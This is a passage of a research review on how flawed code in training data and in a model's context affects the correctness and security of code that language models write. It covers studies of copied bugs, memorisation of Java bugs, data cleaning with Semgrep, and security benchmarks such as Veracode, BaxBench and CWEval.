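When programmers copy from one another, a thousand files may contain the decisions of only a few people. Suppose 1,000 files look up a user by name, and anyone who writes such a lookup has a 10% chance of making it unsafe. If 1,000 people wrote the files independently, the unsafe share would almost certainly fall between 7% and 13%. If five people wrote the lookup independently and each version was copied into 200 files, the expected share would still be 10%, but there would be a 59% chance that no file was unsafe and a 41% chance that at least a fifth were. If one person wrote the lookup for all 1,000 files, there would be a 10% chance that all of them were unsafe.

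In general, if original number i appears in kᵢ files, n is the total number of files, and p is the chance that an author makes the mistake, then

variance of the flawed share = p(1 − p) × Σkᵢ² ÷ n²

If nothing is copied, every kᵢ is 1 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. If each original appears k times, the variance is k times larger. The 1,000 files from five authors therefore give no better an estimate of how often programmers make the mistake than five files would.

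Real copying is much less even than this. In Reid, Rahkema and Walden's data, the average copied vulnerability had 1,010 copies, but a tenth had only one copy, and a single vulnerability had 112,297. Many of the JavaScript copies existed because developers had committed downloaded packages along with their own code.

Copying also spreads fixes. By 2021, most of the projects that had once contained Heartbleed had the fixed file, while the libpng flaw was still in tens of thousands of projects. For widely copied code, a flaw's base rate can depend more on which version people copied, and whether they updated it, than on how often programmers make the mistake. The resulting errors are correlated, which matters for a model that imitates the majority. Removing duplicates from a corpus reduces the effect, but can miss copies that programmers have edited enough to escape detection.

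Errors can be correlated even if nobody copied a file. Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that developers carry techniques, including bad ones, from one project to the next. Students on the same Node.js course could each write a file server from scratch and all make the same mistake in joining the path. A clone detector might find nothing in common between their programs, and anyone counting them would take them for independent examples.

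## What exposure to flawed code does to output

Akhoundali and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbots had learned the path traversal from copies, because they didn't know what the chatbots had trained on. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, worked with models whose training data is mostly public. They looked up thousands of known bugs in that data, asked the models to write the same lines, and compared the results for bugs that were in the data and bugs that were not.

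The study needed models whose training data is public. When the researchers checked the 50 best models on a coding leaderboard in October 2025, only two met this requirement, both versions of StarCoder2. The models in the study are therefore small, with 3 to 15 billion parameters.

### Looking up 16,899 bugs

The bugs came from ManySStuBs4J, a collection of "simple, stupid bugs" in open-source Java projects. Each is a single statement that a programmer later fixed, for instance by changing a name, number, operator or method call. The code before the statement is the same in the buggy and fixed versions, so it doesn't show which one the project had.

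The Stack v2 contains 68 terabytes of code, so the team searched it with Data Portraits, a tool that keeps a compressed record of a corpus. The tool ignores spaces and line breaks, cuts each file into blocks of 50 characters and enters every block in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Hash functions turn each block into several positions in the row, and the tool sets the bits there to 1. To look up a block, it calculates the positions again. If any of those bits is still 0, the block is not in the corpus. If all of them are 1, the block is probably there, although other blocks may have set the same bits. The designers tuned the filter so that these false matches happen in about 0.1% of lookups. The record takes up 90 gigabytes.

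A copied statement can begin anywhere in a block, but any matching passage of 99 characters contains at least one complete block. The team therefore extended shorter statements with code from both sides until they were that long. The matching block then always covers the middle of the passage and at least half of the statement. But the bug and the fix may differ only in the other half, in which case the lookup would match both versions even if the corpus contained just one. Some of the pairs counted as "both" may therefore belong in another group.

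| Found in The Stack v2 | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Both versions | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), who prepared this set of pairs, report in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* that programmers had repaired all of these bugs by February 2019. BigCode's snapshot is more than four years newer, so the bugs in it would mostly have come from unrepaired copies. That probably explains why the fix alone was twice as common as the bug alone. It would also explain why the bugs in the last row had lasted longest, since programmers had more time to copy them.

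"Neither version" means only that this statement, with some of the code around it, was missing. The models could still have seen many similar mistakes in other files.

### What the models wrote

The team tested JetBrains' Mellum-4B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and three sizes of StarCoder2. Each model received up to 2,048 tokens of the code before the statement and wrote five completions at temperature 0.8. A completion counted as the bug or the fix only if it began with an exact copy of that version. The team then sorted the pairs by whether the five completions included the bug, the fix, both or neither.

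In every group, more pairs produced only the bug than only the fix. The models wrote bugs most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. When the corpus contained only the fix, the StarCoder2 models wrote the fix only slightly more often, and SmolLM3 hardly more often. The three sizes of StarCoder2 gave similar results, so a larger model did not protect against bugs within this range.

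This way of counting makes the preference for bugs look stronger than it is. Suppose a model writes the bug 30% of the time and the fix 10% of the time. The chance that five completions include the bug but not the fix is 0.9⁵ − 0.6⁵, or 51%. The chance that they include the fix but not the bug is 0.7⁵ − 0.6⁵, or 9%. The bug is three times as likely as the fix in a single completion, but this count makes the ratio nearly six to one.

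For the 11,286 pairs with neither version in The Stack v2, the models still wrote the bug more often than the fix. They could hardly have memorised these bugs from that corpus, so something other than exposure to the particular bug must explain much of their preference for it.

Exposure may add to it, as the higher rate after bug-only exposure suggests. But the bugs in that group had also lasted about three times as many commits as those in the "neither" group, and Jesse and colleagues had already found that models tend to write long-lived bugs. When OpenAI's Codex reproduced a bug, programmers had taken a median of 265 commits to fix it, compared with 106 when Codex wrote the fix. Programmers have more time to copy a long-lived bug, but a bug may also last because it looks right to reviewers, and a model may assign a high probability to such code. The bugs in the last row might therefore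 have been the most common in the output even if the models had never seen them.

### What the likelihood scores measure

A model's probabilities can also show which version it prefers without generating anything. Al-Kaswan and colleagues gave each model the preceding code and recorded the probability of every token in the bug and in the fix. They then summarised these probabilities in several ways. The most common summary is perplexity:

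perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

n is the number of tokens in the statement, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives token i based on everything before it. Lower perplexity means the model gave the statement's tokens higher probability on average. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix on three of the scores.

| Score | Only fix seen | Only bug seen | Both seen | Neither seen |
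|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 62% | 44% | 51% | 57% |
| Lowest token probability | 68% | 78% | 73% | 76% |
| Highest token probability | 58% | 70% | 65% | 63% |

In most pairs, perplexity favoured whichever version the model had seen, the fix or the bug, as one would expect if exposure mattered. SmolLM3 showed a smaller shift, from 54% to 44%. The published figures for Mellum-4B show perplexity favouring the fix even after bug-only exposure, but this is probably a mistake in the table. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two scores must favour the same version, and Mellum-4B's geometric mean favoured the bug.

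The lowest token probability is the probability of the token that the model rated least likely. This score favoured the fix in every group, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that it "captures something fundamental about code correctness". That is difficult to reconcile with the differences between groups. If the score tracked correctness alone, it should favour the fix about equally in all four groups. If familiarity also affected it, it should favour the fix most when the model had seen the fix. Instead, it favoured the fix least in that group, at 68%, and most after bug-only exposure, at 78%. The other two models in the published tables show the same pattern.

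Statement length may account for part of the gap. Each additional token is another chance for a low probability, so this score tends to penalize longer statements. The fix was longer in 59% of the fix-only pairs and 48% of the bug-only pairs. But length can't explain the whole gap, because the highest token probability has a gap in the same direction even though it should tend to favor longer statements.

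The score also appears to leave out many pairs. Among fix-only pairs that differed by a number, Mellum-4B's geometric mean yielded a preference for one version in 118 cases, and its lowest token probability did so in only 35. The rest were probably ties, because a bug and its fix share most of their tokens, often including the least expected one. Among bug-only pairs, the counts were 158 and 21. The 68% and 78% may therefore come from rather different selections of bugs, and neither is good evidence that the models recognise correct code.

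Al-Kaswan and colleagues describe a conflict between these scores, which favor the fix, and the completions, where sampling can still produce the bug. The two results are compatible because how often a model writes a statement depends on the product of its token probabilities, which neither perplexity nor the lowest probability measures. Suppose a bug has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each and its fix has eight tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The fix has the better perplexity and the higher minimum, but the model writes the bug with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.3%, and the fix with probability 0.6⁸, or 1.7%.

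The effect of exposure varied with the type of bug. For changed numbers, Mellum-4B favored the fix by geometric mean in 74% of pairs when it had seen only the fix, and in 35% when it had seen only the bug. For changed operators, the models favored the fix whichever version they had seen. One possible reason is that the preceding code often shows which comparison the programmer needs but rarely shows whether a timeout should be 30 or 60 seconds, so for numbers a model has to rely mostly on the version it has seen.

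### How often models repeat old bugs

Researchers knew that models wrote bugs more often than fixes before anyone measured the models' exposure to flawed code. Jesse and colleagues had tested nine models, including two versions of Codex, on the same 16,899 pairs of bugs and fixes. The larger Codex model wrote 4,452 of the bugs and 2,267 of the fixes, almost two to one. Across the nine models, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.3 to 2.1.

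In the remaining 10,180 cases, the larger Codex model matched neither version. The researchers examined 401 of these by hand and judged about 90% wrong. The two-to-one ratio therefore describes a minority of the completions, and Codex usually failed in some other way.

The ratio of bugs to fixes also depended on how much information the prompt gave about the programmer's intention. When the researchers placed an automatically generated comment above the statement, the larger Codex model wrote almost as many fixes (5,149) as bugs (5,329). But they had generated the comment from the fixed code, so it may have revealed the fix. A comment generated from the buggy code still reduced the ratio, to about 1.6, but increased the number of bugs to about 6,070.

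Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, studied 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of faults in real Java projects. In one of them, a programmer had written

```
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

where the last variable should have been `p2`. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake when it completed the code. The researchers gave seven models the code before each bug and compared the first line of the answer with the old bug and the fix. They counted a line as correct or buggy according to which version it resembled more, and set aside lines that resembled neither. They did not run the code, so a line in the "buggy" group might work. In a check with ten volunteers, people agreed with the automatic classification in 84% of cases.

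On average, each model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, but their table gives 37% if the seven models' percentages are averaged and 40% if all the buggy lines are combined. Most models were between 15% and 51%, but GPT-4o was far higher, at 83%.

GPT-4o reproduced the old bug exactly in 152 cases and the fix exactly in 151. It seems to have learned both versions of these well-known projects without favouring the bug. When the researchers repeated the test with faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which are less likely to be in the training data, only 21% of its buggy lines were identical to the historical bug. Correct and buggy lines were still about equally common. The two collections may differ in more than age, but these results suggest that memorised code accounts for much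 of the 83% and that the even split does not depend on it.

Reproducing a buggy line exactly is weak evidence that a model memorised it. Many Java statements are short, and the models in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study reproduced bugs exactly even when the lookup found neither the buggy nor the fixed version in the corpus.

The pattern extended beyond ordinary completion models to DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers and produced 192 correct and 178 buggy lines. Voting did not help either. When the researchers took several answers and chose the one most similar to the others, only 51% of the lines that resembled either version were correct. Voting can remove occasional mistakes, but not those that most of the answers share.

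### Only bugs that people made

These tests share a selection problem. The collections contain only places where a programmer wrote the bug, did not notice it, and committed it. They leave out places where programmers wrote the correct line the first time, so the sample is unusually difficult.

Suppose programmers write 10,000 lines of code. For 9,900 of them, the correct line is obvious, and programmers get it wrong one time in a thousand. For the other 100, the wrong line looks right, and they get it wrong 60% of the time. They make about 70 bugs in all, 60 of them in those 100 lines. A model with the same chance of a mistake on each line would also get about 0.7% of the 10,000 lines wrong. But if researchers test it only on the 70 lines the programmers got wrong, it would get about half of them wrong, even if it had never seen any of those bugs.

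The even split in Guo and colleagues' results could arise this way even if the model had memorised no bugs. Their comparison with ordinary code supports the idea that the bug locations are difficult. For each bug, they chose another line of the same kind with no recorded bug, usually from the same file. GPT-4 reproduced 30% of these lines exactly, but only 12% of the fixes.

Selection may also explain why models write more bugs than fixes for code they have not seen. Exposure to buggy code could still do harm, since models also learn programmers' shared habits from their training data. But because selection may affect the bug-to-fix ratio, the ratio can't show how often a model makes mistakes in ordinary work or what removing the bugs from the corpus would do.

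### Removing flawed code and training again

*Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of flawed code directly by changing only the training data. The data came from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2, and consisted of 4.4 million Python functions, each with an English description. The team checked the functions against 686 rules in Semgrep, the code analyser that Akhoundali and colleagues also used. Semgrep flagged 5.0% of the functions for at least one problem and found syntax errors in another 0.8%.

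They then fine-tuned two copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, which had already learned from 2 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a narrower set of examples. One copy trained on all the functions and the other on the 4.2 million that Semgrep had passed. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 functions from their descriptions and opening lines, and the team ran Semgrep on the results.

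| Result | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged by Semgrep | 5.85% | 2.16% | −63% |
| Security warnings | about 5,030 | about 2,760 | −45% |
| Correctness warnings | about 1,880 | about 1,280 | −32% |
| Maintainability warnings | about 47,900 | about 13,800 | −71% |
| Best-practice warnings | about 18,400 | about 4,600 | −75% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 7.13% | 6.68% | −6% |

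Cleaning the data clearly reduced the number of flagged functions without making the model noticeably worse at programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the two copies solved 51% and 50%. Improta and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 6.37, which they interpret as six times higher odds of a low-quality function. For paired results like these, the ratio is calculated only from the tasks on which Semgrep flagged one copy's function and passed the other's. Across all tasks, the rate of flagged functions was 2.7 times higher with the full data.

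Most of the large overall reduction was in maintainability and best-practice warnings, such as those for opening a file without specifying its text encoding. Security and correctness warnings fell by less. Some of the security warnings may matter little in practice. In one example, the first copy used the old hash function MD5 to turn a vehicle's listing number into a code, while the second used the stronger SHA-256. MD5 is unsafe for digital signatures, but the task did not mention any security purpose.

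The team used Semgrep both to clean the data and to judge the output. When they checked 400 of its warnings by hand, almost 98% were accurate, so false alarms are not a serious concern. But any flaws Semgrep missed would have stayed in the cleaned data and gone uncounted in the generated code, so the experiment can't show whether they became rarer.

The second copy also had 6% fewer training examples. A third copy, trained after removing the same number of sound functions at random, would have shown whether the smaller training set mattered. It probably made little difference to the flagged functions, because the effect was so large.

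Both copies had the same earlier training, which must have included flawed code. Semgrep flagged 7.09% of the model's functions before fine-tuning. Training on clean examples therefore seems able to suppress habits learned earlier, although some of the 2.16% still flagged afterward may come from the earlier training. The experiment doesn't show how much better a model would be if its developers had removed the flawed code from the start.

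Most of the syntax errors had another cause. Semgrep had removed every function in which it found a syntax error, yet the second copy still made such errors in 6.68% of its functions, almost as often as the first. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that some errors arise without flawed examples.

The first copy produced flawed functions at about the same rate as its training data (5.85% against 5.0%), but the problems were of different kinds. Maintainability problems made up about a fifth of the total in the training data and two thirds in the output. Many of those in the output were method calls without their parentheses or `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing, both of which are rare in code that people write. The similar rates are therefore partly a coincidence and don't prove that a model reproduces the base rate. Even so, removing the flagged functions also greatly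 reduced the number of maintainability warnings.

Comparing two versions of a dataset can't show whether the harm rises in proportion to the share of flawed code. In an earlier experiment, Cotroneo and colleagues varied that share and found that vulnerable output rose more than proportionally. But they were simulating an attack, with planted flaws and fewer than 700 training functions, so the result may not apply to accidental flaws in a large corpus.

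### How much of the research is causal

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. The researchers found 67 that connect a problem in the data with a problem in the output. They do not count how many of these connections are causal, but write that few studies change one property of a dataset while keeping the model and how it is used constant. Many of the others audit a corpus, compare finished models, or offer flawed training data as an explanation for results that could have several causes.

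Fourteen of the papers connect incorrect, incomplete or outdated training code with incorrect output. One is Improta and colleagues' experiment, included because it slightly reduced syntax errors. The review also describes a more tightly controlled experiment by Fujii and colleagues, who varied the data in an earlier and larger stage of training. They kept the model's design, the number of training tokens, the other data and the training settings the same. The model wrote correct code more often after they removed examples that did not compile.

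Corrections do not always have a measurable effect. In DataRecipe, another study in the review, completely redesigning the training examples improved every model tested. When the researchers separately tried two of the corrections, tidying the code and matching it better to its description, the results varied between models and the overall changes were not statistically significant.

The evidence for security flaws is weaker. Ten papers connect vulnerable training code with vulnerable output, but one of them, Jahanshahi and Mockus's audit, did not test any model's output. Others compare how often Copilot writes vulnerable and repaired versions of the same code, which raises the same selection problem as the Java bugs. The only training experiment the review describes in this group used malicious code that researchers had planted. For accidental flaws, the 45% fall in security warnings in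 Improta and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, though it comes from one small model, one programming language and one analyser.

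## Whether models make errors as often as people do

An ideal imitator would get a task wrong as often as the people whose code it learned from. To test whether real models do, researchers need a human error rate for the same task, measured with the same checks. They must also avoid tasks chosen because people had failed at them, which rules out collections of old bugs like the Java ones. Few studies include a human error rate. Three from 2022 to 2024 come closest to meeting these requirements, but the models they tested are now outdated.

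### Early comparisons with people

Asare and colleagues (2022) had GitHub's code completion tool Copilot write code at points in C and C++ programs where developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot produced the vulnerable version more often than the fixed one, but repeated the mistake less consistently than a human developer would, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies.

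This test has the same selection problem as the Java bugs, so the result doesn't show that Copilot is safer than the developers. The test includes only cases where the developers failed, so even a model exactly as error-prone as they were would look safer unless it failed every time.

Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, took human code, both safe and unsafe, from Java answers to security-related questions on Stack Overflow, posted between 2008 and 2017. They gave the same questions to GPT-3.5 and ran CodeQL, GitHub's code analyser, on both sets of answers. CodeQL needed programs that compile, and only 108 pairs of snippets met all the conditions.

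| | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets with at least one vulnerability | 87 (81%) | 83 (77%) |
| Vulnerabilities in total | 248 | 302 |
| Broken or risky cryptography | 95 | 122 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Badly seeded random numbers | 0 | 16 |
| Infinite loops | 8 | 0 |

Hamer and colleagues emphasise the total number of vulnerabilities, which they describe as 20% lower for ChatGPT than for Stack Overflow (248 against 302, which is 18% lower). Their test for that difference gave p = 0.02, but it treats every vulnerability as a separate observation, even though a single Stack Overflow snippet had 24. When they compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.25). The shares of flawed snippets were also too close to tell apart.

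GPT-3.5 roughly matched the human error rate here, but often with different flaws. Of 274 distinct vulnerabilities, only a quarter appeared in both the human and the GPT-3.5 snippets. Both snippets in a pair were flawed about 75 times, not much more than the 67 expected by chance when four fifths of all snippets have a flaw. The sample was also unusual, because all its questions were about security and CodeQL checked answers from as early as 2008 against the rules of 2024.

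In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in which students wrote functions for a shopping list in C, a language where memory errors are easy to make and often exploitable. One group got suggestions from an OpenAI Codex model, and a control group got none. The assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the control group's. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 completed code that the team could analyse.

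This trial compares students who had an assistant with students who did not, so it doesn't measure the model on its own. The assisted students could edit or reject the model's suggestions. In their code, 63% of the bugs began in lines they had written themselves and 36% in suggestions they had accepted. Turning these shares into error rates requires knowing how much of the code came from suggestions. If 36% of it did, the model and the students would have introduced bugs at about the same rate; if only 10% did, the model's rate would have been far higher. A user study by Perry and colleagues had a less reassuring result. According to Kadam's summary, participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure.

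### Why 40% is not a base rate

Papers on this subject often cite an experiment by Pearce and colleagues (2021). They had Copilot complete a set of scenarios (89, according to *Specification Before Generation*, 2026), and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

Pearce and colleagues built their 89 scenarios around high-risk weaknesses, so each one gave Copilot an opportunity to make a known kind of error. Nobody counted how often programmers make errors in the same scenarios, or how often those situations come up in ordinary work. The 40% is therefore not a measure of how much of Copilot's training data is bad code, or of how much bad code a Copilot user should expect.

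The overall error rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Sandoval and colleagues compare the 40% from Pearce's scenarios with a result from Siddiq and colleagues, who found certain weaknesses in around 2% of Copilot's answers to HumanEval, a set of general programming problems. If one task in twenty resembled Pearce's scenarios and the rest resembled HumanEval, the overall rate would be 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.9%. If half resembled Pearce's scenarios, it would be 21%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rates came from different analysers.

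The choice of analyser can matter just as much. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, cite a set of Copilot programs in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. A human error rate measured by one method therefore can't be usefully compared with a model error rate measured by another.

### Veracode's series

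The longest-running series of current error rates comes from Veracode, a company that sells security testing. Its report *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) ends by recommending its products. Since July 2025, Veracode has given models the same 80 programming tasks, in four languages, without mentioning security, and has used its own scanner to check the answers for four kinds of weakness.

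Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported an average pass rate of about 55%. The average was 56% in July, when the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62% and a top score of 73%, shared by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which it called a record, up from 68%. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, so the best score rose by one point in about a year.

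The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from the choice of models. Vonk also found that the October results for the four weaknesses average 50.4%, below the 62% headline figure, and that Veracode doesn't explain the difference. Similarly, the July averages of 51% for coding models and 52% for general-purpose models can't produce the overall average of 56% if the two groups together cover the same models as that average.

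The separate rates are more informative. The July column comes from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October column from Vonk.

| Weakness tested | Passed, July 2026 | Passed, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

In cross-site scripting, a program puts a visitor's text into a web page without neutralising it, so the text can run as code in other people's browsers. In log injection, a visitor's text reaches a log file with its line breaks intact, which lets an attacker forge entries. In July, the average would have been 85% on a test of only the first two weaknesses and about 14% on a test of only the last two. The headline figure therefore depends on which weaknesses are tested and, like Pearce's 40%, is not a base rate.

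The split looks rather like what an imitator would produce at a low temperature, where mistakes that few people make nearly vanish and mistakes that most people make become nearly certain. Most programmers may use placeholders in database queries but leave line breaks in log messages, though Veracode did not test any programmers. The split could also reflect how difficult each flaw is to avoid. Vonk notes that cross-site scripting usually has a standard safe function, while avoiding log injection means following a visitor's input through the whole program. That is difficult for people, and would be difficult for a model whatever its training data.

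### Attacking the programs

A scanner can miss flaws or flag harmless code. Veracode's headline rate also covers only security, and even a program that does nothing is secure. Researchers therefore increasingly count a program as a success only if it does its job and withstands an attack.

*BaxBench* (2025) was an early large test of this kind. Each of its 392 tasks is to write the server side of a web application. The tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of secure code generation. In the original results from February 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct application 60% of the time. On average, the test's attacks worked on more than half of each model's correct programs.

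Among the thirteen current models Kadam tested, the more capable ones also wrote more secure code. Even so, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark drawn from real repositories.

Agents did even worse on another test. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project. Coding agents had to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. In one case, the code had to build and run a command to mount a disk, and the original version had let an attacker insert other commands. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project.

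Six leading agents produced working code on 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. They produced code that was both working and secure on 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. So at least 65% of each agent's working programs failed a security test.

This design is close to Asare's but uses present-day agents, and it has the same limitation. The tasks were selected because the original developers had written vulnerable code, so those developers' pass rate is necessarily zero. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities in large projects whose fixes changed many lines. An agent that wrote secure code on a quarter of these tasks might be better or worse than an average programmer, and nobody has given the tasks to programmers who had not seen the original code.

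### Whether security has kept pace

To follow changes over time, researchers need to give successive models the same tasks. Santos de Moura and colleagues did this with 32 models from seven companies, using CWEval, a set of 119 short functions that each have a functional test and an attack. Every model wrote each function 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. The prompts did not ask for secure code.

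Each company's newest flagship model wrote more code that was both working and secure than its oldest did. The newest flagships still wrote programs that worked but were vulnerable to the attack, from 13% of all programs for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Models can improve even when the gap stays the same size, as Google's did. The last three rows here follow from the published gap, its change over time and the share of working programs.

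| | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked | 69% | 94% |
| Worked and were secure | 38% | 66% |
| Worked but were insecure (the gap) | 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of working programs | 45% | 30% |

The gap barely changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. A working program from the newer model was a third less likely to be insecure, but the newer model wrote so many more working programs that the gap stayed wide. The gap for OpenAI's flagship models fell more, from about 30% with GPT-4o to 10% with GPT-5, and was 13% with the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

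Newer models are therefore safer on these tasks, although whether security has "kept pace" depends on the measure. Progress has been uneven. The rate of log injection flaws stayed near the maximum in every line of models, which agrees with Veracode's results, and some other flaws came back. For one search task, older models used a plain text search, while the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the user's search term as a regular expression. This adds features but also lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes an extremely long time to match.

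### The missing human baseline

None of the 2026 tests included people doing the same work, but the results do rule out the claim that every model makes errors as often as people do. On CWEval's tasks, the share of working programs that were insecure varied widely between models, so the models can't all match a single human error rate. Differences in training data might explain part of the variation, but most companies don't publish their training data.

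The comparison with Stack Overflow still comes closest to a match, but it covered only one old model and 108 pairs of snippets, and the model's flaws were mostly different from the human ones. The result is compatible with models imitating human error rates, but provides little evidence that they do.

Even if a current model made errors exactly as often as people do, this would be weak evidence that it learned to do so by imitation. Post-training goes beyond imitation and can raise or lower error rates, so a finished model could match people by coincidence, or differ from them even if it had imitated them faithfully at first. A better test would take random tasks from ordinary programming work and give them to programmers and to the same model before and after post-training. The programmers and the model would need to use the same libraries, because a library can prevent mistakes by itself.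 In Santos de Moura and colleagues' results, 73% of working Go programs for checking digital signatures were insecure, compared with 4% in Python, where the library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. The attacks would not need to change, since they work the same way whoever wrote the program.

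## How flawed code nearby changes what a model writes

After training, a model can also pick up a flaw from code in its context. That code may come from the file a programmer is editing or from elsewhere in the repository, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

### What earlier code reveals about its author

Programmers have habits, so the code at the top of a file helps predict the code further down. Suppose half the authors in a corpus are careful and put a flaw in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 40%. With no evidence about the author, an ideal imitator would produce a flawed function 22.5% of the time, the average of the two rates.

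Now suppose the file already contains one flawed function. Careless authors write eight times as many of these, so the probability that this author is careless rises from 1/2 to

0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05) = 8/9

and the expected flaw rate of the next function becomes

8/9 × 40% + 1/9 × 5% ≈ 36%

The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Functions already in the file | Probability that the author is careless | Expected flaw rate of the next function |
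|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22.5% |
| One flawed | 89% | 36% |
| Two flawed | 98% | 39% |
| One sound | 39% | 19% |
| Five sound | 9% | 8% |

A flawed function shifts the estimate more than a sound one, because even careless authors write sound functions most of the time. The average across the whole corpus is still 22.5%, so the imitator makes no more mistakes in total, but it makes more of them in files that already have some. Better imitation wouldn't change this, since 36% is the correct prediction for such a file.

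In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a model learns to identify authors without labels. The model was trained on 10,000 artificial articles of ten statements each. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both. After the model had read five statements, a simple classifier could tell the type of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first type, the model wrote as that type 89% of the time.

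Real authors are harder to sort, but there is similar evidence from larger models. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues that uses questions people on the internet often get wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor, and under 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. Neither the professor prompt nor the conspiracy prompt contained any facts about the questions. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), a classifier could tell weak players from strong ones using the internal state of a model trained only to predict the next character of game records.

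### Early tests with Codex and Copilot

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, predicted that such a model would continue insecure code with more insecure code. Chen and colleagues tested the idea with ordinary bugs. For 30 HumanEval problems, they wrote solutions with a subtle mistake, such as a loop that stops one step early. These programs compiled and often ran, but gave wrong answers. Codex then attempted 158 problems, each preceded in the prompt by three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none.

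Codex wrote correct code less often after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still solved more problems overall. One would expect the gap to grow if larger models are better at telling buggy code from sound code, because a model has to detect the difference before it can imitate it. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that unfamiliar input had simply confused the model, because GitHub contains plenty of similar bugs.

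A much larger drop in a later test probably had a different cause. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug inside the unfinished function. Four small models completed 41% to 55% of the functions correctly from sound beginnings, but only 0.5% to 3.1% from flawed ones. To succeed, a model had to detect the bug and work around it. The bug often didn't change the models' usual completions, which suggests that they failed to detect it, not that they were imitating a careless author.

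The early evidence on security flaws comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), the study that also produced the 40% figure for Copilot. Pearce and colleagues took one function that removes an email address from a database, varied the code and comments around it, and counted how many of Copilot's suggestions allowed SQL injection.

| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
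| None | 6 of 25 |
| Added a safe database function | 0 of 18 |
| Added a vulnerable database function | 17 of 18 |
| Misspelled words in names and comments | 13 of 23 |
| Asked for code "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Replaced "remove" with "delete" in a comment | 9 of 25 |

The effect of the added function is far too large to be chance. It is also too large to be explained by the example of careful and careless authors, in which the flaw rate never exceeds 40%. Programmers probably write most of the queries in a file the same way, so one unsafe query is strong evidence that the next is unsafe too.

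There is only weak evidence that the misspellings acted as a sign of a careless author. Most of the changes Pearce and colleagues tried, including changing one word and asking for secure code, increased the number of vulnerable suggestions, so the original count of six may have been unusually low.

### Coding agents beside flawed code

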